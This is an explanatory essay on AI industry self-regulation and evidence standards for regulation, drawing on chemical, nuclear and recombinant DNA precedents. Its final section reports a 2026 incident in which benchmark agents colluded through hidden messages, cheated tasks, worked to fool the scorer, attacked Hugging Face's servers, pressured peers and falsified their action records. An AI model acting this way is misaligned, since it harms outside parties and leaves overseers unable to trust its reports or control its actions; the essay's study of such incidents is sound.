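A joint limit on progress could help the leading developers even if it did nothing for safety, because they could sell today's models for longer and spend less on replacing them. If the limit were voluntary, they would lose part of their lead to newcomers who didn't follow it, so a compulsory limit that protected their lead would suit them better. This is a good reason to share the FTC chairman's suspicion of the companies' requests.

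Safety rules also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. If tests and auditors cost every developer $20 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $100 million would spend 20%. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, but a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's.

Voluntary limits may also persuade officials that they don't need to act. Toffel and Short mention a deal in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shielded American livestock feedlots from enforcement if they joined a study of their air emissions. The EPA also stepped back from regulating coal ash when electric utilities relied on a voluntary plan instead. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011) recounts in *Changing Business as Usual* that a dam in Tennessee gave way in 2008 and released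 more than a billion gallons of ash.

Even a wise limit would raise a question of legitimacy, which is whether the people it affects have reason to accept the companies' right to set it. A slowdown could prevent a disaster but also delay new medicines, and executives would be making that choice for people who can't vote them out. The same problem applies when executives decide to race.

### Karpf's reply to Amodei

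Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. An industry that regulates itself can serve its own interests without capturing a regulator. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about AI is probably genuine, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause. Karpf also points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

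Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because bank supervision works only when the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another problem, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator who earns a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply for one. Matching that salary would probably make evaluators dependent on funders with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf therefore expects the evaluators' relationship with Anthropic to resemble Arthur Andersen's with Enron, whose misleading accounts the accounting firm approved before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

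A proposal that benefits Anthropic isn't necessarily a bad one. A law requiring every developer to do what Anthropic already does would help Anthropic whether or not it made anyone safer, just as a law requiring airbags would have helped a carmaker that already fitted them. Karpf's argument about enforcement is stronger because it applies even if Amodei is sincere.

Making safety rules legally binding is not enough if the industry writes them. For years the US Interior Department adopted safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the oil industry's main lobbyist. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the federal government had no meaningful rules on testing the cement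 used to seal its well.

Hanley and Rao are suspicious of the companies, but they propose a way to structure AI safety talks between developers until "real leadership arrives in Washington". The talks would be a stopgap, and government would make the lasting decisions. The public would have more reason to trust the talks if the companies published the minutes and admitted outsiders.

### How to tell sincere coordination from self-serving coordination

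The companies reply that they are asking for regulation, not avoiding it. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds the next AI, as well as government power to block dangerous releases. OpenAI has said that no single company should decide the pace. These requests would be odd for companies that wanted to escape control, but making them carries little risk while the president opposes regulation.

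What a company does is better evidence of its sincerity than what it asks for. A sincere company would accept limits that hurt it more than its rivals, and would support a specific bill with penalties even when the bill had a real chance of passing. It would let evaluators publish unwelcome findings and give newcomers a vote on the standards. It would also want a limit to end once developers had dealt with the danger, whereas a cartel wants its restrictions to last. Cartels also usually restrict products that are already on sale.

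The record is mixed by these tests. Anthropic delayed its own training run without waiting for a rival. A company that cared only about its lead would be unlikely to do that. But Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's report, and the standards body it is planning with Google and OpenAI may at first leave out Meta and many developers of open models.

Companies' motives may matter less than they seem to. A company can believe a technology is dangerous and also profit from limits on it, and other industries with partly selfish reasons for regulating themselves have done so both well and badly.

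### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched the Responsible Care program and made it a condition of membership. Companies had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel companies, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that it had never expelled one for breaking the program's code.

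King and Lenox used the emissions that American factories must report to the EPA each year. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared each plant's actual emissions with that estimate.

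Companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to join, and once in the program they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when each company was compared only with itself over time, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore fairly confident that the program did not speed up improvement, but more cautious about saying that it slowed improvement down. They suggest that membership can act as a smoke screen by making careless companies look like careful ones. Emissions across the industry fell by almost half in those years, so a member could easily have credited the program with progress that non-members were making faster.

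Later research found a similar effect on pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for companies choosing whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants.

The same economists found that the program reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method gave an effect less than a quarter as large, but even that smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

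The two results may differ because an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Similarly, an AI developer can fix its own product after a rival warns it about a jailbreak, but most of the benefit of a slowdown goes to people outside the company. Self-regulation is therefore more likely to work for sharing warnings than for slowing down.

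The chemical industry later tried outside checks, requiring every member to get third-party certification from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. One likely reason is that certifiers checked whether a company had the right management systems, not whether it polluted less. The auditors in the White House accord would also check companies' controls rather than their results.

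### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the American nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects their plants. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it ever since.

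The oil spill commission studied INPO as a model for offshore drilling. As of 2010, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spent two weeks at the site, and the evaluation included the operators' performance in a simulator.

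The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the utilities' 26 chief executives and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given that grade since the late 1980s.

Bad grades also cost money. The utilities' mutual insurance company, which covers damage to their plants, charges less for plants with top ratings. A utility that left INPO would risk losing that insurance. INPO can also suspend a member, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

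The utilities also share the cost of harm to the public. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident exceed a plant's own liability insurance, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that after Three Mile Island the utilities realized they were in effect insuring each other. Each therefore had a reason to want outsiders to inspect the others' reactors.

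INPO also has the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The plant's owner did too little about them, and the NRC ordered a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan to restart the plant, a panel that INPO had convened condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Some utilities had challenged INPO in its first five years, according to a presentation published by the think tank CSIS, and the industry responded by giving INPO more authority.

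INPO also has an answer to Karpf's question about pay. It matches industry salaries, and its members fund it through dues, so no single utility can cut off its own inspector's income. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million. Over almost three years, the Frontier Model Forum allocated a little over a tenth of that to research and evaluations.

A typical American reactor had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and by 2007 most plants had none. The rate of industrial accidents fell by a factor of seven. But these figures come from INPO itself and are weaker evidence than the research on Responsible Care. Every plant was a member, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. The system has also failed at times. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through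 the lid of the reactor vessel.

INPO can be open with its members only because it keeps information from everyone else. It doesn't publish its grades, though it tells the NRC about serious problems. This secrecy may be acceptable when a public agency does its own inspections, but if an AI standards body had no such agency behind it, the public would have to trust what the body reported.

### The pause on recombinant DNA research

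Scientists have kept to a pause with far less formal organization. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

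As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. Researchers could resume most experiments in suitably secure laboratories, but the most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research in the United States, issued formal guidelines in 1976.

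Scientists could keep the pause for several reasons. It covered only a few experiments, so laboratories had plenty of other work, and scientists expected the conference to reconsider it within months. Few people had the necessary skills, and most of them knew each other. A scientist who broke the pause might have lost future grants and could hardly have published the result, which removed much of the reason to do the experiment. Little money was at stake, since the first company built on the technique, Genentech, was not founded until 1976.

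Researchers found it harder to comply with the rules once they were competing for a valuable result. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again, but the public learned of the breach only months later.

Senator Edward Kennedy also questioned the pause's legitimacy, complaining that scientists alone had decided both to impose it and to lift it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary moratorium on some of the research at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents studied the research and recommended letting it go ahead with extra safeguards. An AI pause would affect many more people, and developers have no comparable way to ask for their consent.

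### Do AI developers meet the same conditions?

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists five features of effective self-regulation: engaged chief executives, a focus on safety, industry support, accountability and independence. AI companies could choose to copy most of these. The conditions in this table depend more on the industry's structure and on government:

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Recombinant DNA pause | AI developers |
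|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | No, 130 to 160 companies | Yes, 26 utilities in 2010 | Few laboratories had the skills | Yes, but important developers may stay out |
| Visible violations | Rarely | Yes, to inspectors | Yes, once published | Partly |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Insurance costs, lost jobs, shutdown | Lost grants and reputation | None agreed |
| Shared losses | Reputation | Reputation and money | Freedom to do research | Mainly reputation |
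| Little to gain by cheating | No | Largely | Yes, at first | No |
| Threat of law | Laws existed, but no regulator enforced the code | Strong | Growing | Uncertain |

AI developers most resemble the nuclear utilities in their small number. Half a dozen companies could meet in one room and hear each other's safety grades. Evaluators embedded in the companies could also reveal some violations, such as a training run that exceeds the size limit.

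Sanctions are harder to arrange. King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often restrict the penalties a trade association can impose on its members. They suggest leaving sanctions to "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not compete with it. In the nuclear industry, the insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have this role. If an insurer raised an AI company's premium after a bad inspection, it would be pricing its own policy, which is easier to defend in court than a fine agreed among competitors.

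Insurance could also make the companies share losses. If five developers agreed to split equally any damages above the first $1 billion from an accident, one that caused $6 billion of damage would pay $2 billion and the others would pay $1 billion each. All five would have a strong reason to inspect each other. But the company at fault would pay only a third of the bill, so without good inspections the scheme would make each of them more careless.

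AI developers differ most from the nuclear utilities in their temptation to cheat. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO and noted that government regulation had reduced competition between its members. A utility lost few customers by helping a neighbor run its reactor safely. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an industry body can't change that. It may therefore do better to start with rules that place little burden on any member, such as reporting accidents, than with a limit on progress.

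A credible threat of law could make up for some of these weaknesses, since a company gains less from cheating if a regulator may shut it down. Federal officials delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, so companies already know that the government can intervene. But no federal agency inspects developers as the NRC inspects reactors, and President Trump has told the companies to police themselves. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. This makes new legislation more likely, though Trump could veto it.

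Even an established regulator can lose its independence. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The importance of an independent nuclear safety regulator* (2026), a summary of a February roundtable, warns that developments over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence. The participants suggested that INPO and other industry bodies could publicly support a strong regulator. AI developers could also back an agency with the power to act on an inspector's report. Without such an agency, their planned standards body would initially resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

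## How much evidence should governments have before they intervene?

A public agency that could order AI developers to stop would have to decide how sure it must be before using that power. Politicians, academics and executives often answer that AI policy should be evidence-based, meaning that governments should adopt and design it using systematic evidence about risks and what reduces them. Almost everyone supports this in principle, but they disagree about what counts as evidence and what a government should do while it has little.

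Asking how much evidence governments need can mix up three separate questions. Suppose officials want to block the release of a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The first question is whether the model would give that help. The second is whether blocking it would make an attack less likely, which it might not if people could already download a similar model. The third is whether the officials or the developer must prove these things.

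The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. A drug company must show that a new drug works and is safe, so it can't sell the drug if its trials don't settle both questions. Most other products can be sold until someone shows that they are dangerous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 several AI developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. A law that treated these models like drugs would have made the companies wait for a clearer result. If officials could block only models they could prove dangerous, the companies could have released them without the safeguards.

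Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing falls in between. Developers would have to submit to the tests, but officials could block a model only if they found its risks unacceptable. Amodei points out that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that many don't work or aren't safe. An AI model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

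The precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof towards whoever wants to go ahead. Governments adopted a version of it in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, agreeing that when serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They didn't specify how much evidence is enough. A stronger version would ban a technology until its makers proved it safe. No AI developer could meet that standard today, because researchers can't yet give firm assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behavior.

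### The call for a "high evidentiary standard"

The debate about evidence in AI policy grew out of a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. Several members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

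That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The 17 academics argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They defined neither phrase, so a reader could apply the standard to a ban on a model or to a duty to write a report. They also warned that significant legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers didn't clearly understand the risks. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, read many such calls as implying that policy should ignore catastrophic risks until researchers knew more.

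Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, and 19 co-authors made a fuller case in *Science* in July 2025. Their main idea, as Bommasani explains in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), is that policy can help produce evidence faster, so a lack of evidence need not stop governments from acting.

Standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials rely heavily on randomized trials, while economic officials also use forecasts. Nobody can run a trial of an AI catastrophe. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of the veto, therefore accepts simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards, as well as observed harm. It points out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.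 This comparison overstates how predictable AI harm is, since physicists understand nuclear explosions far better than anyone understands what a new model will do. But it still answers the letter to Newsom, because the absence of mass casualties so far is only one piece of evidence about whether they are likely.

The *Science* article recommends that officials focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. To measure it, governments should encourage developers to have outsiders test models before release. Developers should also publish the conditions of these tests, including who paid, how long the testers had and whether they could report bad results. Large developers should have to tell the public more about their safety practices. The article also proposes legal protection for researchers who test models in good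 faith, since many companies' terms of service forbid the jailbreaks that researchers need to use.

Some of its recommendations need little evidence about AI. For example, sellers of the materials needed to make a virus could screen their customers better, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. Officials who doubt that AI adds much danger could still support this.

### Evidence that companies control

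Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. Their paper appeared five months before the *Science* article, so they were replying to the 2024 statement.

Some of the missing evidence is inside companies. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft dealt with the problem but never published a report on what had caused it, so other developers could learn little from the incident. Companies also have a reason not to create such evidence, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw could help a plaintiff in court. Casper and colleagues conclude that developers will tend to avoid writing down dangers unless the law requires it.

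Other evidence is missing because it is hard to gather. Researchers can easily detect a model's openly offensive statements about a group of people, but its subtler biases are harder to find. There is also no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings.

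The published research has its own bias, since much of it comes from companies that regulation would affect. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also found that the 2024 statement did not disclose that five of the 17 academics behind it had ties to companies. The *Science* article does list such ties.

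Officials also get evidence from people who want a particular outcome. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) classifies what commenters cite when US federal agencies consult the public on AI. It contrasts "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice to a policy they favor, with "honest brokers", who use it to widen the options. An agency that heard mainly from advocates could have plenty of evidence and still be unaware of some of its options.

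Casper and colleagues compare calls for evidence in AI policy with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor testifying about tobacco told Congress that it should take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." In 1990 Fred Singer, who opposed action on climate change, called the science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these statements next to one from the letter against SB 1047 and ask readers to guess who said what.

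A call for more evidence can serve an industry, as the comparison with tobacco shows, but it may still be right. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody had comparable evidence in early 2025 that AI would cause a catastrophe. The comparison is more convincing about who holds the evidence. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues describe how the tobacco industry suppressed independent research and how energy companies documented climate risks internally. They don't accuse AI developers of the same conduct, but developers also know things about their products that officials don't.

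#### Fifteen measures to adopt at once

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

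They list 15 measures that a government could adopt without first deciding which risks are real. The government would set up an institute to study AI. Developers would register their most advanced models. They would also document each model's basic features, intended uses, computing power and security, and how to shut it down. They would assess the risks themselves, have outsiders do the same, plan how to reduce them, and monitor models after release. The public would see redacted versions of these documents, regulators would see everything, and courts could compare a developer's practices with those of its peers. The remaining measures are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reporting of incidents.

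By their count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of the 15 in full and five in part. The United States had adopted only one, a national AI safety institute, though several states have since passed their own laws.

Casper and colleagues call the risk from a registration rule practically negligible, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. Outside risk assessments cost more because they need scarce experts and can delay a release. The reply is that leading developers had already promised to do the most burdensome things on the list. Some critics also fear that process rules would lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information those rules produced persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy should work this way.

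### What the two sides still disagree about

By the time the *Science* article appeared, the two sides agreed on most practical steps. Both wanted companies to disclose more, outsiders to test models and governments to collect reports of harm. Neither side thinks a lack of evidence is a reason to do nothing. The *Science* article warns that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty, and cites Casper and colleagues.

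The *Science* article would give developers incentives to test before release, while Casper and colleagues would let governments require it. They also differ about marginal risk. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. But forecasts of those risks will always be partly speculative, so a strict version of this test might never allow a government to act.

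The agreement mainly covers rules that produce information. It doesn't settle when a government should order a developer to delay a model, which is a substantive rule that could involve a major commitment.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments that act on weak evidence may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to the danger. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Amodei mentions an older version, the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

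Bengio and colleagues blame the shortage of evidence on gaps in science and on companies' control of information. Researchers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release poorly predict what happens afterwards. In one experiment they describe, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Outsiders can rarely repeat a developer's work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even when good evidence exists, competition gives companies a reason to hurry, and major laws usually take years to pass.

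The international report shows how quickly evidence can go out of date. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the report, and METR's 80% time horizon for that model was more than twice as long.

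### Should a government act now or wait a year?

An example with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion over its lifetime, and there is a 10% chance that the AI systems it covers are dangerous. If they are, they will eventually cause a $500 billion disaster unless the rule is in place. Without the rule, the expected loss is 10% of $500 billion, or $50 billion, so the rule is well worth its cost.

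But the government could wait a year for a better test and adopt the rule only if the test finds danger. If the systems are dangerous, there is a 10% chance that the disaster will happen, or become impossible to prevent, during that year. The expected loss from the delay is 10% × 10% × $500 billion, or $5 billion. There is also a 10% chance of having to pay for the rule later, which adds $1 billion. Waiting therefore costs $6 billion on average, compared with $10 billion for acting now.

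In general, if *p* is the chance of danger, *h* the chance that a year's delay is too long, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the rule, waiting costs *p*(*hL* + *C*) and acting now costs *C*. Waiting is better when *h* is below *C*(1 − *p*)/(*pL*), which is 18% with these numbers. Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption:

| | Expected cost of acting now | Expected cost of waiting |
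|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| A 30% chance that a year's delay is too long | $10 billion | $16 billion |
| The test reveals nothing | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Officials can repeal the rule after a year, when it has cost $2 billion | $2.8 billion | $6 billion |

Waiting for more evidence is more dangerous when the potential harm is irreversible. For example, if a developer published the weights of a dangerous model while officials waited for test results, a rule adopted afterwards could not recall the weights. Acting before the results arrive does less harm if officials can drop the rule when the test finds no danger.

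If the test reveals nothing, the government will adopt the rule anyway, having run the extra risk for no benefit. A mediocre test can be just as useless. Suppose it misses one in five dangerous systems and gives a false alarm for one in five safe ones. After a reassuring result, the chance of danger would still be about 2.4%, and the expected loss would be $12 billion. This is more than the rule costs, so the government would adopt the rule whatever the test found. If the test missed only one dangerous system in 20, a reassuring result would justify abandoning the rule, but waiting would still cost about $10 billion, the same as acting now. AI tests may well miss real dangers, since some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it.

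The example also assumes that the rule works. If it prevented less than a fifth of the expected loss, it would cost more than it saved, even if everyone agreed about the danger.

Economists have studied the same choice between acting now and waiting for more evidence in environmental policy. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, explains that money spent on complying with a policy can't be recovered, which favors waiting, while lasting damage favors acting. In Pindyck's example, a policy costs $2 billion and brings benefits worth $2.5 billion, but waiting ten years to learn how costly the pollution will be is worth $87 million more than acting at once. If the pollution disappears half as fast, acting at once is worth $162 million more than waiting.

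*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws a similar lesson for climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, and acting early is best when they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. It reports that in realistic studies of climate change, the risk of irreversible damage usually outweighs the value of waiting. However, Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect environmental policy more than irreversible damage does.

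The case for acting early on AI currently looks stronger than the case for waiting, because capabilities grow quickly and evidence about the risks arrives slowly. But governments can change how fast they learn. If companies don't have to share their test results, officials may know little more after a year than they do now. The process rules that Casper and colleagues propose would help governments learn more while they wait, and governments could repeal most of them easily. An order to delay a training run is harder to justify because a developer can't recover the lost time, though a delay of a few weeks is still much easier to reverse than a ban.

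### Can a guessed probability justify anything?

The 10% in the example is invented, and critics say real estimates are too. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". Narayanan also contributed to the 2024 statement and the *Science* article.

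Weighing a rule's costs against its benefits is hardest when the possible loss is enormous. US regulators value preventing a death at around $13 million. At that rate, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing it would justify a $10 billion rule. Nobody can tell a chance of one in ten million from one in ten billion. The same reasoning could justify rejecting the rule, because there is some tiny chance that an AI system it delayed would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

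This is a good reason to reject arguments that depend on a tiny probability and an enormous loss. The objection is weaker when the probability may be substantial. In the example, having the rule is better than never having it if the chance of danger is above 2%. Officials can use that figure without a precise estimate if they have good reasons to think that the true chance is well above or well below it. A government that refuses to estimate the chance, and rejects a rule it believes would work, is still acting as if the chance were below 2%.

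Officials can also break a danger into steps that researchers can study separately. For a biological weapon, they could ask whether a model gives novices correct instructions, whether novices can follow those instructions in a laboratory, and whether novices could buy the materials. The combined estimate of the risk would still be uncertain, but experts who disagreed about it could say which step they disputed.

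Uncertainty doesn't always favor precaution either. When Pindyck widens the range of possible damage in the 2001 example without changing its average, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. With the wider range, the best outcome is less damaging, so society would have more reason to regret having already paid for the policy. In *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (2006), Pindyck accepts that an unknown tipping point is a reason to act earlier and more strongly, but asks where this should stop, and whether countries should, for example, cut their greenhouse gas emissions to 1930 levels.

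### What early rules can get wrong

Amodei, who now wants binding regulation, thought it would have been premature in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected future models to pose biological risks and to act dangerously on their own, but did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Anthropic instead supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could later use this information to write more precise rules.

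Rules based on computing power show how an early choice can go wrong. Several governments decided to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In the 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues complained that no solid evidence supported the chosen thresholds. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers have since improved their models by using more computing power when the models answer questions. A model can therefore become more capable without crossing a threshold. Casper and colleagues think such thresholds are good enough for deciding who must register a model, since a mistake would do little harm. But they would want a careful comparison of costs and benefits for a rule that stopped developers from releasing certain models.

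In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues describe how early technical decisions about the internet persisted even as new risks emerged, and conclude that governments should think about safety while the important choices are still open. But a bad rule can also last a long time, because companies and officials organize their work around early laws, which makes those laws harder to repeal. In the example above, acting now cost $2.8 billion if the government could drop the rule after a year, and $10 billion if it could not.

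Some of the harms of regulating too early are hard to see. If a rule delays a model that would have helped researchers find a new medicine, nobody can identify the patients the medicine would have saved. Casper and colleagues worry that evidence-based policy neglects disasters that have not happened yet, but it can overlook lost benefits like these just as easily.

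## What evidence is there that AI needs government intervention now?

In 2026, AI models broke into several companies' computers during tests, and Google found criminals using AI to build an attack on a software flaw that nobody else knew about. Officials therefore have more to go on than Governor Newsom had in 2024, when the debate was mostly about harms that nobody had seen. How much they can conclude depends on the kind of evidence:

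| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | That a failure really happens | How often it will happen |
| Controlled tests | What a model does in a chosen situation | How often that situation will arise |
| Field data | How much harm people suffer now | What more capable models will do |
| Expert judgement | Which dangers informed people take seriously | Who is right when they disagree |
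| Forecasts | What follows from certain assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

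Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI to find out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

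Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they worked out how to produce the right code for any task by cheating. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the code. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and secondarily to find answers. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, although agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

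The agents gained nothing by doing this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the code.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and a few recruited others to do the same by pressing them. Agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the records they examined, all small and obvious tests. When agents gave a reason for tampering with records, it was always to trick the scorer, never people, but a person relying on those records would still have been misled.

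The known damage was modest. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no large theft in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken.

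Under their agreement with OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity. The records were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them.

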